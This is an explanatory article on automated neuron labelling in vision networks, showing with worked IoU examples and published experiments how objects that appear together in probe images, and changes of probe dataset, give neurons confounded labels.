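# How co-occurring objects in probe images give neurons in vision models the wrong labels

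## How a neuron gets its label from a set of images

Automated neuron labelling methods attach names to the internal parts of a trained neural network. In computer vision, the network takes in the pixels of an image and returns an output such as the name of an object or a type of scene. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit a collection of example images. No programmer writes the network's internal steps, and it is almost impossible to tell from the weights what any one part does. A label such as "dog" or "chequered" is a short guess at what one part responds to.

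Researchers label individual neurons, also called units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that outputs a single number for each input as a unit. Examples include a channel of a convolutional network and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network trained to split a layer's output into separately interpretable components. The number a neuron outputs for an image is its activation. A convolutional channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of numbers, called the activation map, which researchers usually average into one number (pooling). Some layers of vision transformers, a newer architecture, already give one number per neuron, and *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses those numbers as they are.

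To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers show the trained network a set of images and see which ones raise the neuron's activation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, call this set the probe dataset. It is typically not the data the network was trained on. A concept is any nameable thing or property that an image may contain, such as grass, a boat or the colour red, and the label is the concept (or sometimes a longer phrase) that the labelling method assigns to the neuron. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a good label describes both which inputs strongly activate the neuron and which do not. The second requirement is easy to neglect when researchers look only at images that activate the neuron.

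### Network Dissection

At first, people labeled each neuron by looking at the image patches that activated it most and writing down what the patches had in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this, partly because networks were growing too large to inspect by hand.

Their procedure needs images in which someone has already marked where each concept is. Bau and colleagues built Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, from existing collections: ADE (scenes, objects and parts), OpenSurfaces (materials), the Describable Textures Dataset, and two sets of annotations for Pascal images, one for objects and one for parts. Ramaswamy and colleagues count the two Pascal sets as one and report four source datasets with over 1,190 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended account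 of the method, gives the exact total as 1,197.

Most of the annotation is pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". On average, a colour has about 59,000 sample images, an object 491 and a scene 38. A concept needed at least ten images to be included. When a concept has so few images, other things that happen to appear in them can strongly affect which neurons get its label.

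For one neuron $k$, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the trained network and store the neuron's activation map $A_k(x)$. The weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Gather the activations from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Scale each activation map up to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points by weighted averaging. Mark every pixel at or above $T_k$. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask $M_k(x)$.
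4. Compare this mask with the annotated mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, and compute the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept, and the concept becomes its label.

IoU is 1 when the neuron's mask and the concept's mask coincide and 0 when they never overlap. The intersections and unions are summed over the dataset before the division, which gives one score for each pair of neuron and concept. The sums leave out images with no annotations in the concept's category, because a missing texture label, for example, may only mean that nobody labelled textures in that image. Because each neuron has its own threshold, every neuron is "on" at about 0.5% of positions, however weak its activations are.

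The cut-off of 0.04 looks odd, because two masks of the same size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the value as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units exceed it even in the network with the most interpretable units. The value is low partly because the neuron's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that fills a tenth of all pixels therefore can't score much above 0.05, even if the neuron's whole mask lies inside it. Bau and colleagues argue that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is a fair defence for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it does little to show whether a particular label is right.

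Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a neuron's most strongly activating regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet (an early image classifier, here trained on scenes), the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The procedure labelled one neuron "crosswalk", while the human label was "horizontal lines". Both fit the highlighted patches, since a crosswalk is made of lines, so the patches alone don't show which of the two must be present for the neuron to activate.

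Some evidence suggests that single neurons deserve names. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that last layer, which preserves all the information in the layer but replaces each neuron with a blend of many. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So arbitrary directions in the layer don't generally match nameable concepts as well as its neurons do.

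The method's main limitation, which Bau and colleagues acknowledge, is that it works only as well as its dataset. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly or get the nearest available word. Pixel annotation is also expensive, so later methods dropped it. A 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation model. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one vector space, to measure how well each image matches each word in a list, so it works with any unlabelled images and any vocabulary. MILAN, from the same year, is a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of top-activating images, the probe images that activate a neuron most. Describe-and-Dissect, the method of *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), captions such images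 and has a language model condense the captions into a label. All of these methods still label a neuron by comparing its activations with the contents of a finite set of images.

### Activation vectors, concept vectors and scores

Oikarinen and colleagues brought the evaluation methods of 19 studies under one notation, and it serves equally well for choosing labels. Number the probe images from 1 to $n$. For a given neuron, the activation vector $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists its activation on each image. For a given concept $t$, the concept vector $c_t$ has a 1 for each image that contains the concept and a 0 for each that does not. (A fraction is also possible, for instance the share of raters who see the concept in the image.) A score $s(a, c_t)$ measures how well the two vectors agree, and the method returns the concept with the highest score:

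$$\text{label} = \arg\max_t \; s(a, c_t)$$

If $B(a)$ stands for the activation vector with its high entries set to 1 and the rest to 0, and $|\cdot|$ counts the ones in a vector, IoU becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{IoU}}(a, c) = \frac{B(a) \cdot c}{|B(a)| + |c| - B(a) \cdot c}$$

The numerator counts images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, and the denominator counts images where at least one of these is true. Network Dissection uses the same ratio, with one entry per pixel instead of one per image. Using whole images loses information, because a pixel mask separates a cat from the box it is sitting in, while a whole-image vector records only that the picture contains both.

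In a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six images show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only on the pets, so $B(a) = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The concept "dog" has the vector $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$ and an IoU of 2/3. "Cat" gets 1/3. "Animal" is present in all six images and gets 3/6. "Pet" matches exactly, so it gets 1 and correctly becomes the label.

If we add the invented detail that the dogs and the cat were photographed on sofas and the other animals were not, the vector for "sofa" is also $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, so "sofa" also scores 1. This happens without any change to the neuron, because the score depends on the network only through $a$ and otherwise on which images someone happened to collect.

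### Learned shortcuts and confounded labels

A correlation between two concepts can cause problems during training or during labelling, and people often describe both problems in the same words.

Co-occurrence is better known as a problem in training data than in probe images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target of a task to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The paper's running example is a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so that correlation exists in the world. Other correlations come from how people collect data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A network can learn to rely on either kind of correlation.

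Networks have often relied on spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists classifiers that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the image corner and "wolf" from snow in the background, and a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation. Accuracy stays high until the model is used on data from another source. Researchers therefore want to look inside the network, where a neuron labelled "snow" might reveal that a wolf classifier relies on the background.

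Neurons are labelled after the network has been trained, so the choice of probe images can affect a neuron's label but not what it responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond to cartons but are labelled "cat", because cats so often sit in cartons, and neurons that respond to spiderwebs but are labelled "spider". Such labels are confounded, meaning that they name a concept that appears alongside the neuron's real trigger in the probe images but does not activate the neuron. A confounded label may disappear with a different set of probe images, unlike a shortcut the network learned in training, which remains whichever images are used. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that labels change when only the probe images are changed.

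The term "spurious correlations" can be confusing because papers use it for different failures. Oikarinen and colleagues use it for a failure of labels, where the highly activating images all share a concept but other images with that concept leave the neuron inactive. Delzer and Bender use it for a failure of the model. *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines a spurious feature as one that predicts whether a concept is present, although the concept could occur just as well without it. That definition concerns linear classifiers trained on a network's activations, but it also applies to labels. "Cat" predicts the carton neuron's activation quite well, but the neuron would be just as active if there were no cat in the image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such classifiers only to generate hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by causal intervention.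 The same caution seems right for a label chosen by $s(a, c)$, since it is also correlational evidence.

A wrong label can lead someone auditing a model to the wrong decision. Suppose an auditor finds a neuron labeled "snow" that strongly influences the output "wolf". If the neuron really responds to snow, the network has learned a shortcut and needs correcting. If it responds to wolves, and got its label because the wolves in the probe images stand in snow, the network is fine and the correction is wasted or even harmful. The reverse error is probably worse, because an auditor expects a wolf classifier to contain a neuron labeled "wolf" and so wouldn't investigate one that actually responds to snow.

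*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* audits a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes. In one late layer, 41.65% of the neurons were labelled "fishing". Pruning all of them left the average accuracy at 95.26% and did not change the accuracy of any class, and the paper concludes that these neurons are irrelevant to the task. Another 29.74% were labelled "pink" or "purple". Pruning those had a much greater effect, which the paper takes as evidence of a spurious correlation between the colours and classes such as forest and residential land. Pruning shows that these neurons affect the output but doesn't test their labels, so that conclusion depends on the labels being correct. If the labels are confounded, the neurons respond to something other than pink or purple.

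Correlations in the training images and the probe images often have the same origin. Oikarinen and Weng label a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, with images from ImageNet's own validation set, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe datasets that resemble the training data. There are good reasons for that advice, but it also means that concepts which appeared together in training will appear together again during labelling. If nearly every wolf in the probe images stands in snow and nearly every snowy image contains a wolf, a snow neuron and a wolf neuron have almost the same activation vector, and no score computed from that vector can reliably separate them. Discordant images, which contain one concept without the other, could separate them. Examples are a wolf on grass or a snowfield with no wolf.

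## How co-occurrence moves a label to the wrong concept

Suppose that in some set of probe images every picture of a boat also shows water, and every picture of water also shows a boat. The concept vectors for "boat" and "water" then have their ones in the same places, so any score of the form $s(a, c)$ gives the two labels the same value:

$$c_{\text{boat}} = c_{\text{water}} \;\Rightarrow\; s(a, c_{\text{boat}}) = s(a, c_{\text{water}})$$

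The labels "boat" and "water" tie for every neuron, including one that responds only to boats and one that responds only to water. They also tie under all 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues compare, from IoU to correlation. Some methods allow logical formulas as labels, but "boat AND water" and "boat OR water" have the same vector as "boat", so they tie with it too. The choice of label then depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the word list.

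In real datasets, two concepts can occur in exactly the same images. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher defined 43 concepts (colours, shapes, numbers and symbols) for a benchmark of 50,000 images of German traffic signs and assigned them to the types of sign. The octagonal shape and the word "stop" belong only to the stop sign, so their vectors are identical. These images can't show whether a neuron responds to the octagon or to the lettering.

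More images from the same source don't help. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a score on the probe images as an estimate of the score over the whole source that the images came from. For common scores, the error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of images. They prove that labelling finds the right concept with high probability under two conditions. The concept must be on the list of candidates, and its true score must exceed every rival's by some margin $\Delta > 0$. The probability $p$ of a wrong label then satisfies

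$$p \le |C| \, e^{-\Delta^2 n / 4Q^2}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts, $n$ the number of images and $Q$ a constant that depends on the score. If two concepts always appear together, $\Delta$ is 0 and the exponential equals 1 however large $n$ is. The bound becomes $p \le |C|$, which is true of any probability.

### An example with 1,000 images

Pairing is usually less than perfect, and then the discordant images determine which label scores higher. The following example uses invented numbers. The neuron responds to water, and a collection of 1,000 images gives these counts:

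| The image contains | Images | Neuron above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and water | 48 | 45 |
| Boat only | 2 | 0 |
| Water only | 12 | 4 |
| Neither | 938 | 0 |

The neuron is active on 45 of the 50 images with a boat and on 4 images with water but no boat, so the IoU for "boat" is 45/(50 + 4) = 0.83. It is active on 49 of the 60 images with water and on none without water, so the IoU for "water" is 49/60 = 0.82. The neuron is therefore wrongly labeled "boat", because that label has the higher IoU.

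"Boat" scores higher because the neuron stayed below the threshold on 8 of the 12 water-only images. "Water" therefore has 11 mismatches, those 8 and 3 images of boats on water that the neuron also missed. "Boat" has only 9, which are the same 3, the 2 boat-only images and the 4 water-only images on which the neuron was active. One more active water-only image would reverse the result, with "water" scoring 50/60 = 0.83 and "boat" 45/55 = 0.82. Switching to another score doesn't necessarily help. The correlation between the on/off activations and the concept vectors is also higher for "boat" (0.904) than for "water" (0.898).

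Writing out both IoUs shows why only discordant images matter. Let $n$ be the number of images of each kind and $m$ the number on which the neuron is active, with subscripts $bw$ for both concepts, $b$ for boat only, $w$ for water only and $0$ for neither:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{boat}} = \frac{m_{bw} + m_b}{n_{bw} + n_b + m_w + m_0} \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{water}} = \frac{m_{bw} + m_w}{n_{bw} + n_w + m_b + m_0}$$

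The terms $m_{bw}$, $n_{bw}$ and $m_0$ appear in the same places in both formulas, so any difference between the two scores comes from the boat-only and water-only images.

If the collection instead had 100 images of each kind and the neuron responded at the same rates as before (94%, 0%, 33% and 0%), it would be active on 127 images. "Water" would score 127/200 = 0.64 and "boat" 94/233 = 0.40, so the neuron would get the right label by a wide margin. When the four kinds are equally common, the concept with the higher score is always the one whose images activate the neuron more often when the other concept is absent.

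However, the boat-only rate of 0% comes from only two images. If the neuron's real rate on such images were above 33%, "boat" would score higher in the balanced collection. A neuron that responded to one boat-only image in three would respond to neither of two such images about 44% of the time. So a researcher who didn't already know that this was a water neuron couldn't safely treat those two images as representative of 100. They would need more photographs of boats out of the water, either real or edited.

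### Too few discordant images

The example contains only 14 discordant images. Most of the other 986 show neither concept and leave the neuron inactive, so they have no effect on IoU. Yan and colleagues show that the effective sample size for IoU is the number of images where the concept is present or the neuron is active, which is 54 for "boat". At 95% confidence, their formula allows an error of up to 0.18 for 54 images, while the two labels' scores differ by only about 0.02. The bound is cautious, and the errors in two scores computed from the same images tend to go in the same direction, but such a small gap is still weak evidence for choosing one label over the other.

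When a concept is rare, some scores are harder to estimate accurately than others. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that occurs in one image in a thousand and found that estimates of AUC had much larger errors than estimates of IoU. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it.

They also propose a way to measure how much a label depends on chance. They draw images at random from the probe dataset, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and then label the neuron again. They repeat this 100 times and keep labels, starting with the most frequent, until the kept labels account for 95% of the runs. In the boat example, a rough calculation gives "boat" in about 60% of runs and "water" in the rest, so the procedure would return both labels, which is a useful sign that the data are limited.

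Resampling doesn't reveal a correlation in the source collection, though. If the collection held 100,000 images in the same proportions, nearly every run would return the wrong label, "boat", because the resampled sets would contain boats and water in the same combinations as the original.

Real datasets sometimes lack discordant images, which Heidemann and colleagues call "independent samples". They wanted to compare a model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on images where both concepts are present or both are absent. To include a pair of concepts, they needed at least one image with and one without each concept in each group. Only 18 of the 903 pairs of traffic-sign concepts met this condition. Traffic signs are an extreme case because regulations fix which colours, shapes and symbols go together. For a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with 112 annotated attributes, the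 same paper reports results for 5,095 of the 6,216 possible pairs.

Heidemann and colleagues studied networks trained to output concepts, which is a different problem from labelling neurons, but one of their results suggests that the number of discordant images matters as well as the correlation. They generated pictures of simple 3D shapes and varied how often a torus appeared with an icosphere, a ball made of flat triangles. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations, apparently in part because there were fewer discordant images. When trained at a correlation of 1 and tested on images where the shapes were uncorrelated, the network was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time.

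In practice, a neuron's top-activating images may give little evidence for telling co-occurring objects apart. For the spiderweb neuron described by Bouanani and colleagues, the fifth most activating image shows a web with no spider, and the other top-activating images show a spider and a web. The fifth image is good evidence that the neuron doesn't need a spider, but only pictures of spiders away from their webs could show whether a spider is enough without a web. In the same paper, one method labelled another neuron "resort area" and a second method labelled it "thatch palm". Palms often grow at resorts, so separating these labels requires images of palms in other places and of resorts without palms.

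### A concept missing from the vocabulary

If the right concept isn't on a method's list, the method can label the neuron with a concept that often appears alongside it. In another example with invented numbers, a neuron responds to grass, but annotators marked cows and not grass in the images. The neuron is active on exactly the 60 images that contain grass. Cows appear in 45 images, 40 of which also contain grass, so the IoU for "cow" is 40/65 = 0.62. The method labels the neuron "cow" unless another annotated concept has a higher IoU.

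This example has plenty of discordant images, with 20 showing grass without a cow and 5 showing a cow without grass. They lower the score for "cow" to 0.62, but "grass", which would have scored 1, can't be chosen because nobody annotated it. The score for "cow" is still far above the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires, so it is unlikely to raise suspicion. The guarantee from Yan and colleagues doesn't apply because it assumes that the right concept is among the candidates, which is hard to check without already knowing what the neuron responds to.

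In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues report a neuron whose label changed when they added concepts to the list of candidates. Their method, INVERT, chooses the concept with the highest AUC. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories as candidates, it labeled one neuron "African chameleon". Earlier studies had found that networks trained on ImageNet sometimes rely on Chinese watermarks, because some classes contain many watermarked pictures. The researchers therefore took 100 random ImageNet images, laid Chinese text over 50 of them and Latin text over the other 50, and added both kinds of text to the candidates. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

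This is good evidence that the first list lacked the best available label. It is weaker evidence about co-occurrence, because the paper doesn't explain why "African chameleon" scored highest before. The experiment also changed both the images and the vocabulary. The new images showed Chinese text over random pictures, apart from the things it usually appears with, and this alone could have improved the label. Annotating the watermarks already present in ImageNet would have tested the effect of the vocabulary separately.

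A missing concept can hide a learned shortcut from an auditor. In a ResNet18 (another image classifier), Bykov and colleagues found that a "Chinese text" neuron had one of the three largest weights into the output "carton". The original list of concepts didn't include Chinese text, so no neuron could have received that label.

### A threshold that passes only the clearest images

The threshold is partly responsible for the wrong label in the boat example. Only 49 images pass it, but 60 contain water, so even a perfect water neuron would count as inactive on 11 of them, and "water" couldn't score above 49/60. The excluded images probably show water less prominently, such as in a puddle or a glass on a table. A water neuron is likely to be most active on images of harbours and open sea, which are also where the boats appear.

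Suppose a lower threshold makes the neuron active on 47 images with both, 11 with water only and none without water. "Water" now scores 58/60 = 0.97 and "boat" 47/61 = 0.77. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. If the neuron is active on only 20 images and all of them show both, "boat" scores 20/50 = 0.40 and "water" 20/60 = 0.33. Whenever every active image contains both concepts, the IoU of each is the number of active images divided by the number of images with that concept. The rarer concept therefore scores higher, so a boat neuron and a water neuron would both get the label "boat".

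*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports that changing the threshold changed the labels, and that lowering it favoured some categories of concept over others. The paper objects that methods following Network Dissection examine only exceptionally high activations. Its method groups a neuron's non-zero activations into several ranges and finds the best-matching formula for each. For the invented water neuron, it might give "boat" for the highest range and "water" for a lower one.

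Such a disagreement would be informative, but it wouldn't prove that the first label was confounded, because the neuron could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Lowering the threshold also lets in weak activations that may have little to do with the neuron's main trigger.

Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron whose label was "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. The IoU for "ocean" was 0, although ocean scenes were among the nine images that activated the neuron most. They calculated AUC from the activation averaged over the whole image, while IoU counts only the positions above a high threshold. A moderate response spread across a seascape would raise the average without passing the threshold anywhere, which may explain the difference. The two scores also disagreed across the neuron's layer, where labels chosen by IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, hardly better than the 0.5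 expected from chance.

### What pixel masks can and cannot separate

Network Dissection breaks many of the ties described above because it scores pixels, not whole images. "Boat" and "water" have different concept vectors even if they appear together in every image, because each image has some pixels that show only a boat and others that show only water. If the neuron's mask covers the water, it hardly overlaps with "boat", so the neuron gets the label "water".

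There is some indirect evidence that location helps. When Yan and colleagues resampled the probe images for a ResNet-50, Network Dissection, which uses masks to locate concepts, gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, which scores whole images. They suggest location as a possible reason. But the methods also use different scores and tend to return different kinds of concept, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masks.

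Masks aren't always necessary either. Bykov and colleagues tested labelling on the outputs of a segmentation network, where the correct label of each output is known from its training. INVERT, which used only whole-image labels, was right for 98.77% of the outputs, compared with 95.06% for Network Dissection, which used masks. The test used 24,237 images and 80 types of object, so most pairs of objects probably had enough discordant images. The test was also easy because training had fitted each output to one of the concepts on the list, whereas neurons inside a network have no known correct labels.

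Masks work less well when the activation map is coarse, because they can extend past the object's edges. In one comparison, Bykov and colleagues used maps of 7 by 7 positions. If the image is 224 pixels wide, a common size, each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose that a boat of 20 by 20 pixels sits where four blocks meet, and a neuron that responds to boats is active in all four. Ignoring the smoothing from interpolation, its mask covers 4,096 pixels, of which 400 show the boat and the rest water. If the image contains 10,000 pixels of water, the IoU in this image is 0.10 for "boat" and 0.36 for "water", so the neuron matches "water" better even though it responds to boats.

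Scene labels cause a different problem because they cover the whole image. In a picture of a harbour, every boat pixel and every water pixel is also a harbour pixel, so only other pictures, such as one of a boat on a trailer, can show a boat without a harbour. IoU gives some protection, since a small mask inside a whole-image label scores low. It gives much less when water fills most of the picture, because the masks for "water" and "harbour" nearly coincide.

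Even a precise mask only shows where the neuron is active. La Rosa and colleagues ask whether a neuron that responds to pictures of planes recognises planes or only planes in the sky. Annotated regions reduce this ambiguity because they show whether the activation falls on the plane or on the sky around it. But a neuron in a late layer receives input from a wide area around each position, so it could be active on the plane's pixels only when sky surrounds them. Its mask would then look the same as that of a neuron that responds to planes in any setting. To distinguish the two, researchers need images of planes without sky around them, such as planes in hangars.

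### Neurons that respond to several things

Sometimes a neuron does respond to both concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives the common explanation that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't have a separate direction for each concept, so neurons often encode several. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a popular model in which such a neuron is active when any of its concepts is present, as in "water OR river".

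Polysemanticity is a property of the neuron, while confounding is an error in the label. The top-activating images can look the same in both cases, because they may all show boats on water. The discordant images are where the differences appear:

| What the neuron responds to | Boat and water | Boat only | Water only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | active | inactive | active |
| Boats | active | active | inactive |
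| Boats and, separately, water | active | active | active |
| Boats only when on water | active | inactive | inactive |

Real neurons respond less consistently than this. The water neuron in the example was active on only a third of the water-only images, so a researcher has to compare how often the neuron is active on each kind of image, and needs enough images of each kind to estimate those rates.

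Oikarinen and colleagues classify the mistakes by whether the label is too broad or too narrow. A label that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is too narrow, and they count a spurious label as too broad. But a confounded label can be both too broad and too narrow. In the boat example, the neuron was inactive on the 2 images of boats without water and active on 4 images without a boat.

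A researcher who mistakes a confounded label for a sign of polysemanticity will describe the web neuron as "spiders and webs", which keeps the false label "spiders". If the researcher instead assumes that a neuron has only one trigger, they may dismiss a second real trigger as an accident of the image collection and leave it out of the description. When a label changes with the probe images, the new images may have corrected an error or revealed something else the neuron responds to. The "African chameleon" neuron could be an example of either. Its high AUC for "Chinese text" doesn't rule out a separate response to chameleons, which researchers could test by showing it chameleons in pictures without any text.

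## What happens to labels when only the probe images change

The most direct way to measure how much labels depend on the probe images is to label one network twice, with different images each time. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with a ResNet18 trained on the Places365 dataset to classify photographs into 365 types of scene. They ran Network Dissection once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. The network's weights and the labelling code stayed the same, so any change in a label must come from the images or their annotations.

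In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both collections, and about half of them got very different labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 such neurons (49%) in the main text, including the version published in 2023, but 69 (56%) in the supplement and 56% in their conference slides. The higher count is better supported because the supplement lists all 69 neurons with both of their labels.

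For each of these neurons, the supplement also gives the IoU of both labels in both collections. Five examples:

| Neuron | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | IoUs of the two labels in ADE20k | IoUs of the two labels in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 and 0.011 | 0.000 and 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 and 0.018 | 0.000 and 0.201 |
| 172 | car | bus | 0.055 and 0.000 | 0.015 and 0.101 |
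| 341 | sea | boat | 0.153 and 0.014 | 0.000 and 0.076 |
| 337 | water | boat | 0.072 and 0.031 | 0.053 and 0.109 |

Some of the changes are hard to make sense of. Seven neurons got the label "pool table" with ADE20k, but with Pascal they got the labels "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor".

The 56% figure depends on which labels count as very different. The supplement counts "car" and "bus" as very different but "runway" and "airplane" as similar, although a runway looks nothing like an airplane and the two often appear in the same picture. Only 24 of the 123 neurons got exactly the same word with both collections, but that test is too strict because it counts "plane" and "airplane" as different labels. The 123 also exclude any neuron that passed the cut-off with only one of the collections. Whether such a neuron gets a label at all depends on the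 images, so 56% probably understates the effect for the whole layer.

### Why the labels changed

Some of the changes may be due to co-occurrence, because different objects appear together in the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at random images of several scenes and found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Pascal's pictures of tree farms also contain people, unlike ADE20k's. A neuron that responds to beds would therefore be active on images that also contain cats and people in Pascal, and curtains and lamps in ADE20k.

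But the collections also differ in other ways, any of which could change a label regardless of co-occurrence. One is how common each concept is. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences in the distribution of images caused the changes they found.

The effect is easy to see in Network Dissection because it always marks the 0.5% of positions where a neuron is most active. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to dogs, and a dog fills a fifth of every picture it appears in (an invented figure). Dogs then cover 2.4% of all positions in Pascal, so the whole mask can lie on dogs. In ADE20k they cover only 0.1%, so at least four fifths of the mask must lie on something else. If the neuron's next-highest activations came from shaggy rugs, and rugs covered exactly the remaining 0.4%, "rug" would have an IoU of 0.8 and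 "dog" an IoU of 0.2. The label would change from "dog" to "rug" even if no picture contained both.

The two datasets also name concepts differently. For 20 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label was "bus", "airplane", "train" or "potted plant", and that label always scored exactly 0.0 in ADE20k. Elsewhere in the supplement, ADE20k has "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant" for what seem to be the same things, so the zeros probably mean that ADE20k has no annotations under Pascal's names. Pascal may likewise have no annotations called "sea", since three neurons labelled "sea" with ADE20k were labelled "water" with Pascal. If so, the score of 0.0 for "sea" on neuron 341 is little evidence of whether that neuron responds to the sea.

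Ramaswamy and colleagues considered another explanation, that the neurons are polysemantic and each collection brings out a different trigger. They checked whether both of a neuron's labels passed 0.04 in the same collection. This happened for only 7 of the 69 neurons, which they took as confirmation that polysemanticity was not the cause.

This check is weaker than it looks, because a low score for "horse" in ADE20k could mean either that the neuron doesn't respond to horses or that ADE20k contains very few of them. For the 20 neurons just mentioned, the Pascal label probably couldn't score in ADE20k at all. Rare concepts are also limited. A neuron's mask covers 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04 even if the neuron responds to every instance. An object that appears in one image in a thousand and fills a fifth of that image covers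 0.02% of positions.

The 7 neurons that passed may not be polysemantic either. Their label pairs include "water" and "boat", "water" and "bird", "table" and "wineglass", and "waterfall" and "mountain". The two things in each of these pairs often appear next to each other, and the activation maps in this layer are coarse, so a neuron that responds to only one of them could pass the cut-off for both.

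Neuron 337 is probably the best real example of the boat and water problem in this data. Both labels scored above zero in both collections, so a missing word can't explain why "water" won in ADE20k and "boat" won in Pascal. The neuron may respond to boats, and ADE20k's boats may be so small that the mask spills over onto the water around them. It might instead respond to water, and Pascal might contain more pictures in which a boat fills the part of the scene with the most water. It might also respond to both. All three explanations fit the four scores, and only tests with discordant images could show which is right.

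Some labels would change by chance even between two random halves of ADE20k, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how many. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the 56% comes from differences between the collections. The resampling procedure by Yan and colleagues could estimate it, but their stability guarantees wouldn't cover a swap between collections, because they assume that all the images are independent draws from one source.

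Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of names. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect 32 concepts from the layer's activations, separately on ADE20k and Pascal. This is the first step of TCAV, a method that uses the weights of such a classifier as the concept's direction in the layer. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is perpendicular. For "rock" the similarity was −0.024.

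Both directions have the same name, so the vocabulary can't explain the difference between them. This is good evidence that the meaning of a concept vector depends on its images, though again there is no comparison between two halves of one collection. Each classifier has hundreds of weights, and even two samples from the same source could produce rather different weights.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how closely each collection resembles the training data by retraining only the network's final layer on that collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to Places365. This is only a weak reason to prefer the ADE20k labels, because a collection can resemble the training data and still contain few discordant images.

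### Changing labels by altering the images

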